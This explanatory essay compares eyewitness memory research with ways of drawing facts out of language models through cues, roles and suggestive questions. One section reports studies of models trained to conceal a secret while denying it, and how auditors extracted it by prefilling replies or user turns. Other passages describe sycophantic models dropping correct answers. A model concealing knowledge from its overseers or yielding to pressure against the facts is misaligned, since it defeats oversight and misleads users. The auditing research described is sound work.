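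The researchers first tested whether the content of the model's thinking mattered by replacing it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." did consistently worse than the repeated version, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode.

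Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation a model can do as it processes more tokens. In one case, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A single sentence of filler didn't correct the error, but a long stretch did. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

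Describing the setting of an event might help a model recall it just by adding text to the prompt, regardless of the text's content. A fair test of context cues would therefore compare the description with meaningless text of the same length, just as Milne and Bull compared each instruction with a request to try again.

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison in their next experiment. They had another model extract the facts from each stretch of thinking, remove those that only restated the question or gave away the answer, and list the rest. Gemini then answered the question with thinking switched off and the list in its context. It found the correct answer considerably more often with the facts than with filler of similar length. Gemini did even better when thinking mode stayed on and the list replaced the thinking, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far less text.

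They call this effect factual priming. For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning first, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Encoding specificity fits this example well, because the first nine kings probably come just before the tenth in an encyclopedia article, so the list may recreate the wording from which the model learned the name.

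These comparisons measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct, which gives credit for lucky guesses. But the model had the same number of attempts with facts as with filler, so luck alone shouldn't favour the facts. Facts could still improve the guesses without reviving a stored answer, for instance by narrowing the choice to kings of one dynasty.

### When the recalled facts are invented

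A model can also make up false cues. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 reasoning traces for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Part of this gap must come from the questions. A model with little information about a botanist is likely to invent both her university and her birth year, without the first invention causing the second. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with true ones and fitted a line. The slope was about 0.85 for both sets of questions. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts make a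 wrong answer more likely. But random variation in the success rates would also flatten the line, and some of those rates were based on as few as ten answers.

Another of their calculations better shows the size of the effect. For each question, they compared the accuracy of all answers that followed thinking with facts in it to the accuracy of only those where every fact was true. Averaged over questions, accuracy rose from 30.2 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. Because the first group includes the second, these differences are smaller than a direct comparison of true and false facts would give. Even so, such small gains suggest that much of the original gap came from hard questions.

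Checking the intermediate facts could still be useful. An interviewer who can't verify the botanist's birth year may be able to look up where she studied. If the model has invented the university, its answer about her birth year deserves less trust, whether or not the first error affected that answer.

### The first token of the answer

People with a name on the tip of their tongue often recall it when they hear its first sound. With this in mind, Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the correct answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

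The cue occasionally turned right answers into wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it corrected 46 percent of the wrong answers but changed 5.5 percent of the right ones to wrong. More surprisingly, it corrected about the same share of errors in larger models as in smaller ones. Excluding the three weakest models, that share was 40 to 50 percent across models with one billion to 72 billion parameters.

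Many answers seem to go wrong at the first token. Once a reply starts with "Ha", for example, the model is unlikely to answer "Boardwalk". When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, its uncertainty at the first token predicted whether the answer would be correct almost as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer. Uncertainty at the second or third token predicted this much less well.

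The cue helped in all seven languages that Sok and colleagues tested, but less in Russian than in English or Spanish. The first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, while an English one usually contains several. Sok and colleagues connect this difference to encoding specificity, because a longer token specifies the stored answer more fully. The difference is equally consistent with a longer token simply giving away more of the answer.

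### Training a model to write the cues

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to supply cues for another. The first model receives a question and up to ten retrieved facts that are not enough to answer it. It then adds facts of its own, each written as a subject, relation and object, such as "Oasis, formed in, Manchester". A second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers using the combined list. Training rewards the first model when the second answers correctly.

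With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions from 24.4 to 31.3 percent. The cues helped even without retrieved facts. On one of the sets, the second model got 30.0 percent right when given facts from the trained model and 24.2 percent when given facts from an untrained one.

The gains were smaller on questions about single facts, which are closer to what an interviewer would ask. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points on three sets of such questions. An older method, RECITE, prompts a model to recite relevant passages from memory before it answers. It needs no training and raised accuracy by 1.8 to 6.1 points on the same questions. With a newer model, Qwen3 8B, the two methods performed more similarly, and the trained cues did better on two of the three sets.

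Ying and colleagues argue that the added facts come from the model's weights. They had GPT-4o judge whether each added fact followed from the retrieved facts, and for every model they tested, at least 80 percent did not. This rules out copying from the context window, but an invented fact wouldn't follow from the retrieved facts either, so the check doesn't show how many of the added facts are confabulations.

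### When a cue carries the answer

An objection to all these cues is that the model may work out the answer from the cue, just as someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

The simplest controls replaced the correct token with something else. A random token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points. A plausible but wrong token, chosen from those the model had ranked highly, also lowered accuracy. On a set of trivia questions where Llama 3.1 8B normally got 66 percent right, the correct token raised accuracy to 86 percent and the plausible wrong one lowered it to 52 percent. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference.

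These controls rule out a benefit from merely starting the reply for the model, but they don't answer the objection. Someone who guesses Paris from a "P" would guess London from an "L", so a wrong cue should hurt whether the model is retrieving or guessing.

A better check is to compare first tokens by how many answers they begin in the whole set of questions. If the cue worked only by revealing the answer, tokens that begin just one answer should help most. For questions where the correct token was not among the model's own likely candidates, Sok and colleagues compared the cue with the best result the model could have reached from those candidates. The cue beat that benchmark by about 8 points for unique tokens and by 10 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers. The advantage almost vanished for tokens shared by more than 20 answers. This counts against the simplest version of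 the objection, though a token that begins 20 answers in the set may begin only one that suits the question.

The crossed-cue control addresses this more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place, and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. Because every token was right for one question and wrong for the other, peculiarities of the tokens cancelled out.

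Both cues, the correct token and the wrong one, changed most of the original answers at similar rates, so following a cue is very little evidence of what a model has stored. But each model continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

So the models do seem to have some information about the right answer beyond its type, though that information might not include the fact itself. A model asked which Norwegian painter made a particular painting may continue "Mun" more confidently than "Vel" because Munch sounds Norwegian and Velázquez doesn't, even if it has stored no link between Munch and the painting. Narrower answer types, such as cities instead of places, gave a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't remove such clues.

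The main control for related facts is to delete statements that reveal the answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed every statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had chosen. They kept statements that mentioned the answer in another context, but removed those too in a stricter version. The remaining facts then helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

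No filter of this kind can remove facts that together imply the answer. A list of Nepal's first nine kings doesn't include Birendra, the tenth, but it lets the model answer a question about the tenth king by recalling who succeeded the ninth. The model must still have stored that succession, so the list does bring out knowledge, though it may be a different fact from the one the interviewer asked about.

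Ying and colleagues have the weakest protection against this objection. They removed the correct answer from the retrieved facts, but the first model is rewarded for adding any fact that leads the second model to the answer, including one that states it. In that case the second model has copied the first model's answer. The first model may well have recalled a stored fact, but no cue has helped the second one to recall anything.

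None of these experiments shows how often a cue leads a model to the right answer about a fact it has not encoded. Sok and colleagues provide a rough substitute by dividing the errors according to whether the model could also find the answer by thinking, in at least one of 16 attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token corrected 60 percent of the errors that thinking could fix and 27 percent of the others. For the 70B version, the figures were 61 and 34 percent.

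If the model had encoded exactly the facts it got right by thinking, a successful cue would roughly double the odds that a fact was encoded. But one success in 16 can be luck, and the model may have encoded some facts it got wrong even after thinking, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A cleaner test would use facts that appeared after the model's training ended, because any correct answers it gave with the help of a first token would then have to be inferences or guesses.

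### Cues that an interviewer can use

An interviewer who can supply the first token of the correct answer nearly always knows the answer already. Guessing the token is risky, because a plausible wrong one makes the model less accurate than no cue. Misleading questions similarly make witnesses less accurate. First-token cueing is therefore a way to study recall on questions whose answers researchers already know, and Sok and colleagues present it that way.

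The cognitive interview gets around this problem by having the witness try each letter of the alphabet. Sok and colleagues did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B, starting its reply with each of 36 characters in turn. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the answers was correct. But the program had to choose among them by the model's own confidence, which was usually higher for the answer it would have given anyway. The procedure gained about as much as beam search, a standard technique that keeps several partial answers while the model generates text. A witness who reaches the right letter may recognise the name at once, but the model's confidence is only a weak sign that an answer is correct.

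Related facts are more practical, because an interviewer can get them without knowing the answer. The interviewer could ask the model what else it can recall about the botanist, check those statements against other sources, and put the confirmed ones into a fresh context window with the original question. Asking the same question with filler of equal length in place of the facts would show whether the facts themselves made a difference.

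This might well produce more correct answers. Whether it would also help distinguish correct answers from confabulated ones is unknown, because Gekhman and colleagues measured how often the model found the right answer but not how the same treatment affected its made-up answers. If true facts about the botanist make the model's guesses more consistent to the same degree as its memories, the interviewer will have no more reason to believe a more consistent answer.

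## Changing perspective

A change of perspective changes which facts seem relevant to a witness or a model. It works less directly than related facts, which point towards one particular answer. In the cognitive interview, a witness to a bank robbery might take the cashier's role and think about what the cashier would have noticed. The best-known evidence that this can help comes from students who read a story about a house.

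### The burglar and the home buyer

In *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (1977; journal publication 1978), Anderson and Pichert gave 39 students a 373-word story. Two boys skip school and go to one boy's home because his mother is never there on Thursdays. The house has a leaky roof and a damp basement, but also a colour television and a rare coin collection. Some students read the story as if they were burglars, the others as if they wanted to buy a house. After a 12-minute vocabulary test, they wrote down everything they could remember. About five minutes later they tried again, and this time half of them had to take the other viewpoint.

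Raters had earlier judged 15 ideas in the story to be much more important to a burglar and 13 to be much more important to a home buyer. The table gives the percentage that each group recalled.

| Viewpoint when reading, then at second recall | Burglar ideas, first recall | Burglar ideas, second recall | Home-buyer ideas, first recall | Home-buyer ideas, second recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, then burglar | 68 | 69 | 39 | 35 |
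| Home buyer, then home buyer | 70 | 68 | 58 | 58 |
| Home buyer, then burglar | 54 | 64 | 58 | 56 |
| Burglar, then home buyer | 73 | 61 | 37 | 42 |

Students who switched viewpoints recalled an extra 7.1 percent of the ideas that had just become important, while students who kept their viewpoint lost 2.9 percent of the ideas that remained unimportant to them. The gain was small, about one idea per person.

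The students changed viewpoint only after they had read the story and recalled it once, so the change can't have affected what they stored while reading. A student who read as a burglar, and remembered the damp basement only when thinking about faults in the house, must have stored that detail during the reading. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the memory was available all along but not accessible at first.

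Anderson and Pichert considered three explanations. The new viewpoint may have given students a search plan, so that they went through categories such as "things worth stealing" and found items under each. Students may have remembered the extra items the first time but left them out as irrelevant. Or they may have reconstructed them, as someone who remembers eating beef at a restaurant might conclude that there was red wine.

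To choose between these, they ran the experiment again with 16 students, all of whom switched perspective, and interviewed them afterwards. Nine of the 12 who gave a usable answer insisted that, the first time, they had written down everything they remembered. Only one convincingly described leaving things out. She had remembered the jewels but skipped them because they wouldn't come with the house. Seven students described searching by category. One had been thinking about whether anything was wrong with the rug upstairs when the basement came to mind.

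People don't always know how their own memory works, and Anderson and Pichert treat these reports as a starting point. They also argue that nobody would guess that the mother is out on Thursdays. That is fair, but someone could easily guess that an old house has a damp basement. Their scoring counted only ideas that were in the story, so an invented detail such as a necklace would not have appeared in the results. The experiment is good evidence that a new viewpoint brings out stored details, but it doesn't show how many false details come with them.

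The basic finding seems solid. InThinking, a site for teachers, describes a replication by Borland and colleagues (1987) with 214 students in Melbourne and a story twice as long. ThinkIB's *Anderson and Pitchert (1978)* reports that the replication supported the original result. The effect may not last, though. In *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, Keenan (1986) had people recall stories from a new viewpoint either immediately or after a week. Recall shifted with the viewpoint in the immediate group, but after a week people still recalled more of what had mattered to the viewpoint they had when reading. The delayed condition is more relevant to police interviews, which often take place days after a crime.

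Switching perspective also made students drop details. In the second experiment they gained 10 percentage points on the newly important ideas and lost 21 on the others. The students who went from burglar to home buyer recalled 68 percent of the burglar ideas at first and only 36 percent afterwards, so they repeated at most about half of those details. The details they dropped were all true and stored in memory. A few students mentioned that they had deliberately left out what no longer mattered, despite the instruction to write down everything. The disappearance of a detail after a change of perspective is therefore very weak evidence that the witness made it up.

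### Why interviewers often leave the instruction out

Nobody has shown that the instruction adds much to a real interview, and on its own it did no better than "try again" in Milne and Bull's experiment. The story experiment also differs from an interview because the students had read the whole text, including everything a burglar would care about, whereas a customer at the door of a bank has not seen what the cashier saw. If the interviewer asks what the cashier must have noticed, an obliging witness may infer that the robber had a gun under his coat, because a cashier would hand over the money only to someone with a gun. Someone reading the transcript could not tell this inference from a memory.

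This is the main objection to the instruction, and it is somewhat persuasive even though the early tests of the cognitive interview found no rise in errors. Those tests used all four instructions together, so a few speculative details from one instruction could easily have gone unnoticed. The harm might also outlast the interview, since *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* links the perspective people adopt when retelling an event to changes in their memory of it.

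When Kebbell, Milne and Wagstaff surveyed British police officers in 1999, changing perspective was among the parts of the cognitive interview that officers used least and found least useful. It takes time, it can confuse a witness, and a defence lawyer can ask whether the witness was describing the crime or imagining it. The self-administered booklet leaves out changing perspective. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with recall by category, in which witnesses still search their memory under new headings but don't have to imagine someone else's perspective.

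### Expert roles and factual accuracy

An interviewer can change a language model's perspective by giving it a role, by attributing a claim to a different person, or by having it write the user's side of the conversation. Giving it a role is the most common method, and many people start a prompt by telling the model that it is an experienced doctor or lawyer. If this worked as the burglar's viewpoint did for the students, the role would bring out facts from the expert's field that a plain question would not.

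Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested 12 roles on six open models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 71.6 percent with no role, 68.0 percent with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 percent with a long one. Accuracy fell in all four groups of subjects.

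Expert roles had more mixed effects on open-ended answers. On a test where a model grades each answer out of ten, they raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Mistral 7B correctly answered 35 in 36 when asked for the chance that two dice total at least three. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it added three and six and got nine outcomes.

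Hu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a role puts it into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that any irrelevant text before a question lowers scores and more text lowers them further. Testing an unrelated passage of equal length would help to distinguish the two. For two of the models, which other developers had trained on worked solutions, every role raised scores in the same three categories, whatever its subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text. Gekhman and colleagues saw similar gains from repeating "Let me think."

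Roles do change the style of an answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares answers to 1,140 open questions with and without 38 expert roles, and finds that answers given in a role are rated higher for depth of expertise and lower for clarity. These ratings did not check whether the answers were factually correct. An interviewer should be wary of this combination, because an answer can sound more like a specialist's without containing more true statements.

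Roles can also change which requests a model answers. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor, the share of harmful requests that the models refused on one test rose from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. The one-paragraph role description could not have changed the models' stored facts, so a role can change many of a model's answers without changing its knowledge.

These are small models by late 2026 standards, and the loss may well differ in the strongest ones, but the figures still give a rough limit for interviewing. If accuracy falls from 71.6 to 68.0 percent, at least 5 percent of the right answers must have become wrong, and more if the role also corrected some wrong answers. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than where the answers came from, so it remains unknown how often confabulated answers survive a change of role.

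### Attributing a claim to someone else

Prompting a model to adopt a third-person perspective can make it much more likely to keep its opinion. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested 17 models in conversations where the user kept up the pressure, and measured how soon and how often each model changed its position. In a debate, the third-person prompt reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, by up to 63.8 percent. However, a model that changes its position less often is not necessarily more accurate.

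*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that, in several languages, models objected less often to a false statement when the prompt attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that the user's claimed level of expertise makes no difference. These results are compatible because a textbook is a different kind of source, not just a more expert user.

A prompt that attributes a false claim to someone also puts the claim in the context window, so a model may be responding to the claim itself rather than to its source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out a way to separate these influences. It takes questions that four recent models answer correctly, adds a statement in favour of one wrong option, and varies only the source of the statement. If the models adopt the wrong option equally often no matter who endorses it, their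 errors have little to do with pleasing the user.

Third-person wording can also be used instead of giving the model a role. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put 864 opinion-survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of real people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In one version, the model had to imagine being a person of a given nationality, and in another, it had to state how an average person of that nationality would respond. The right answer in both versions is the survey result, which makes this an unusually clean comparison between playing a person and describing one.

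The wording barely mattered for 835 of the questions, but for the other 29, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, the third-person version led to fewer refusals and more accurate answers. It improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as the role did. Models without post-training gained essentially nothing, which suggests that the wording got around a learned reluctance to answer and did not improve recall. The models' answers moved closer to each country's average opinion, but matched the spread of opinions within the country slightly less well.

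Attributing a belief to someone can also lead a model to misread the question. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes research in which models did not reliably acknowledge that a user held a false belief. An interviewer who asks what a witness believes, or what people once believed, should check that the model's answer describes the belief rather than the facts.

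### Writing the user's turn

A chat is a single text in which markers show where each user or assistant turn begins. Post-training mostly shapes what the model writes as the assistant, but the model can continue the text after either marker. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) uses this to test whether models anticipate how a person would react to a reply.

Marks and colleagues (2025), who had trained a model to hide an objective, suggested another use. If training teaches the assistant to keep a secret, the restriction may not apply when the same model writes the user's part. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this on models they had trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another followed a coded instruction hidden in the prompt. The third answered every personal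 question as if the user were a woman, or in a second version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when the original question asked for the secret directly. In the last two rows, the auditor also saw a second text whose opening words the researchers had supplied.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
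|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the model's reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also a reply written as the assistant, with the opening supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also a turn written as the user, with the opening supplied | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Writing the user's turn was the most successful method in all three cases, and in two of them it revealed the secret almost every time. But the middle row shows that supplying the first few words of the assistant's reply worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement probably came from the supplied opening and only a few points from changing the speaker. Neither method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed that particular English word.

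The gender result can't be a fixed guess, because it averages over models trained for women and models trained for men. A model that always wrote "woman" would have scored 50 percent. An auditor with only one model can't rule out a fixed guess this way. A model with no secret would also complete the user's sentence, and the invented secret would look just like a real one. If the auditor has access to a version of the model from before its final training, comparing the two versions' answers would help.

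These models had learned to withhold information. Whether the method helps when a model fails to recall an ordinary fact is much less clear. Users mostly ask questions because they don't know the answers, so a model that realistically imitates a user may write as someone who doesn't know the fact. If it then gets the botanist's birth year wrong, the error may reflect the imitated user's ignorance rather than the model's.

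### The medieval physician

The same difficulty affects every comparison between roles. Suppose an interviewer asks a model to speak as a physician in Paris in 1300 and explain what happens to blood in the body. If the model plays the role well, it follows Galen, the ancient authority on whom medieval medicine relied, and says that the liver makes blood from food and the body uses it up. Without the role, the model explains that the heart pumps blood in a circuit, as William Harvey argued in 1628. The answers contradict each other even though the model has stored both the modern fact and the old doctrine.

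Agreement between the two roles can even be a sign that the model knows less. Suppose medieval doctrine gives the wrong answer to 60 of 100 medical questions. A model that knows both modern medicine and medieval doctrine perfectly will give the same answer in both roles to only 40. A model that has never learned the doctrine may put modern answers into old-fashioned language, and so give the same answer in both roles to nearly all 100.

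*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) contains a milder version of this case. Its prompts tell a model that its memory ends in a certain year and that it must treat anything later as never learned. Each of the 689 test questions has an older answer and a newer one. The model succeeds by giving the older answer, which doesn't show whether it knows the newer one.

Looking inside the model doesn't easily solve the problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question $q$ with correct answer $a^+$ and incorrect answer $a^-$, the classifier gives each answer a score $\phi$, and the researchers added up the differences:

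$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

A positive margin means that the classifier rates correct answers as more factual. When a short conversation established that it was "opposite day", the margin turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier so that it still worked on opposite day. They then replayed two scripts in which a model gradually takes on a role. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it explains chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

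For basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it turned negative, so false answers now looked factual. The effect was much weaker when the prompt clearly presented a science fiction story as a story. The classifier may be tracking what counts as a correct reply in that conversation rather than what the model has stored about the world. That would explain why it fails when the role calls for a false answer.

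The stability of the science questions suggests that comparing roles should still work if both roles would give the true answer. An interviewer could ask the model to give the botanist's birth year as a museum curator who looks after her plant collection, and then, in a fresh context window, as a historian of the town where she lived. Neither role calls for a false year, so if the curator says 1871 and the historian says 1874, faithful role-play can't explain the difference, and at least one answer is wrong. The prompts should be of similar length and give the same instruction about guessing.

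An interviewer can also compare what the model says in a role with what it reports about people in that role, as Zahraei and colleagues did with nationalities. If the model, answering as the physician, says that the liver makes blood, the interviewer can ask it separately, without a role, what physicians in 1300 taught about blood. These two questions have the same answer, so a mismatch would suggest that the model's knowledge of medieval medicine is unreliable, unless it refused or softened one of the answers because the subject was sensitive.

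A role can also bring out a correct detail that the model did not give when asked plainly, like the damp basement in the students' second account. Playing a role can't give the model a fact it never stored, although the model might still guess or infer it. This evidence is useful only if the interviewer can check the detail elsewhere, but the interviewer can compare the curator's and historian's answers without knowing the true year. Questions about invented botanists would show how often the two roles agree on a made-up year.

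## Suggestibility: how questions change answers

Suggestibility is the tendency to adopt information or wishes that the questioner conveys. An interviewer who asks the curator or the historian for the botanist's birth year leaves the model to supply it, but the question "Why did her family leave Wales after her birth there in 1871?" already contains the year, a country and a move. Suggestibility can spoil any test based on repeated questioning. A confabulated answer looks consistent if every question contains it, and a model may drop a stored answer because the user seems to want a different one.

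### One verb in a question

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and answered questions about it. Nine students were asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Four other groups of nine got the same question, each with a different verb in place of "hit".

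| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 31.8 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Smashed | 40.8 |

Changing the verb changed the students' average speed estimate by up to nine miles per hour, while the real speed of the cars hardly affected it. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. Students estimated 37.7 mph on average for the 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes. They had so little idea of the speed that they had little basis for resisting a hint in the question.

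Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student unsure whether a car was going 30 or 40 mph might pick the higher number after reading "smashed". Or the word might make the student remember a worse accident, in which case the student should also remember other false details.

They tested this with 150 students and a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty answered a speed question that used the verb "smashed", 50 answered one that used "hit", and 50 got no question about speed. A week later, all of them answered "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question. So a yes-or-no question draws some false answers even without a suggestive verb, and "smashed" added about ten more.

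Higher speed estimates explain only part of the difference. Among students who estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27 percent of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9 percent of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they hear afterwards merge into a single memory. Their results fit that idea, but students who never noticed the road surface could have given the same answers by remembering the word "smashed" and reasoning that there must have been glass.

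### Does a suggestion change the memory or the answer?

Many later experiments used the same design. People watch an event, receive false information about it in a question or a summary, and then take a memory test. They report the false detail more often, and the true one less often, than people who were not misled. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual test can't show that misleading information damages the original memory. In their experiment, students saw slides of a theft by a maintenance man who had a hammer, and some then read a text that mentioned a screwdriver instead. On the usual test, a choice between "hammer" and "screwdriver", 72 percent of the students who had not been misled were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had been misled.

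Suppose that 40 of 100 witnesses remember the hammer and the other 60 never noticed it. Without a misleading text, the 60 guess and half of them are right, so 70 witnesses choose the hammer. Now suppose that 30 of the 60 remember reading about a screwdriver. They choose the screwdriver and the other 30 guess, so the number choosing the hammer falls from 70 to 55, although nobody has lost a memory.

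McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test removes the suggested item and offers a hammer or a wrench. Nobody can choose the screwdriver, so all 60 witnesses guess again and the score should return to 70, unless the text has destroyed some memories of the hammer. If $m$ is the share of witnesses who remember the hammer, the share who answer correctly is

$$P = m + \frac{1-m}{2}$$

On this test, 75 percent of the students who had received no misinformation answered correctly, compared with 72 percent of those who had been misled. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the misleading text had left the students' original memory intact.

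Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that this conclusion was plausible but that the test might not be sensitive enough to establish it. By the formula, a score of 75 percent implies that half the students remembered the hammer, and a score of 72 percent implies that 44 percent did. The three-point gap could easily be chance, but if it is real, about one memory in eight was lost. The gap in scores is only half the gap in memory because students who forget the hammer still guess correctly half the time.

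Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, changed the test again, asking witnesses to say "yes" or "no" to each object instead of choosing between two. A witness could then accept both the hammer and the screwdriver, which the forced choice did not allow.

*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, considers the same problem for witnesses who discuss a crime with each other. A witness may repeat another person's mistake because disagreeing is awkward, because the other person seems more likely to be right, or because the witness has come to remember it that way. The paper describes an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) that separates the first two reasons. People picked a culprit from a line-up after a confederate of the experimenters had picked the wrong person. When people believed that the police and courts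 would use the results, they followed the confederate less often if the task was easy and more often if it was difficult. Higher stakes evidently make people less likely to agree out of politeness, but more likely to rely on someone else's answer when they doubt their own memory.

Some witnesses do seem to end up with false memories. In another experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, people marked the details in their own accounts that they remembered only from a fellow witness. They marked about half of the false details that had come from that person, and believed they had seen the other half themselves.

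### Yielding and shifting

The psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson built a scale that measures two kinds of suggestibility. The interviewer reads out a story containing 40 ideas, too many for anyone to remember in full, and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of which suggest something false. *Yield* is the number of false suggestions the person goes along with. The interviewer then tells the person that some answers were wrong, regardless of how many were right, and asks all the questions again. *Shift* is the number of answers that change.

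Bain and Baxter (2000) gave the test to 56 people and found that an abrupt interviewer produced higher Shift scores than a friendly one. They suggest that first answers to leading questions depend on fairly stable mental abilities, while changes after criticism are more sensitive to the social situation. Other experimenters varied the feedback separately from the questions and found that Shift resulted from the criticism rather than the leading content.

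Both measures are easy to use with language models. To measure Yield, an interviewer puts false details into questions and counts how many the model accepts. To measure Shift, the interviewer replies "Are you sure?" and counts how many answers change. The interviewer must challenge every answer, right or wrong, because challenging only the mistakes would reveal which answers are wrong.

### When the witness has to make something up

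Interviewers can also lead people to invent a false detail themselves. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed people a film clip in which a man falls, and then asked where he was bleeding. He was not bleeding, but the interviewer insisted on an answer. A week later, some people remembered the injury they had invented as part of the film. This was more common if the interviewer had told them the answer was right. Psychologists call the procedure forced confabulation.

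(*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* is the opposite case, because there the machine misleads the human. Its experiment produced false memories on 36.4 percent of the critical questions after an interview by an agreeable chatbot, against 10.8 percent with no interview.)

A good first interview might protect witnesses against such questioning. Memon, Zaragoza, Clifford and Kidd (2010) found that witnesses were more resistant to misleading questions if they had a cognitive interview first. *Misleading Suggestions can Alter later Memory Reports even Following a Cognitive Interview* (2014) reports the opposite result. People watched a crime video, then either had a cognitive interview or did an unrelated task, and then heard a summary with false details. Those who had been interviewed later repeated more of the false details.

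The form of the misinformation may explain the conflict. In an earlier experiment by LaPaglia and Chan, recalling a bank robbery made people more susceptible to a misleading narrative but less susceptible to misleading questions. Only the narrative retold much of the plot around each false detail. *Telling a good story* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2019) varied the plot separately from the format. Early recall increased suggestibility in both narratives and questions when the plot was included, but not when it was left out. Shuffling the plot sentences also removed the effect.

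According to LaPaglia and Chan, an early test draws people's attention to the same details when they come up again, so they learn the false version better. A coherent story helps the false detail fit in with the rest of the memory, whereas a bare question makes it easier for people to notice that the detail conflicts with what they saw. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* attributes the direction of the testing effect to the delay between the stages. A cognitive interview therefore does not reliably protect against misleading information.

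It probably isn't one for models either. An early, accurate account stays in the context window and could act as evidence against a later suggestion. But when Dutta, Patil and Bajaj contradicted small models that had just answered correctly, the models still abandoned their answers. Forced confabulation is also easy to reproduce with a model. If the interviewer forbids "I don't know", the model has to produce a year for the botanist, and that year stays in the context window for the next question.

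### False premises and trusted sources

A question contains a false presupposition when its wording implies something untrue, as "smashed" implied broken glass. A model can correct the presupposition, ignore it or answer as if it were true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered competition problems to ask for proofs of false statements. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time. Mathematics is a demanding case because the model has to work out that the premise is false and can't just recall it.

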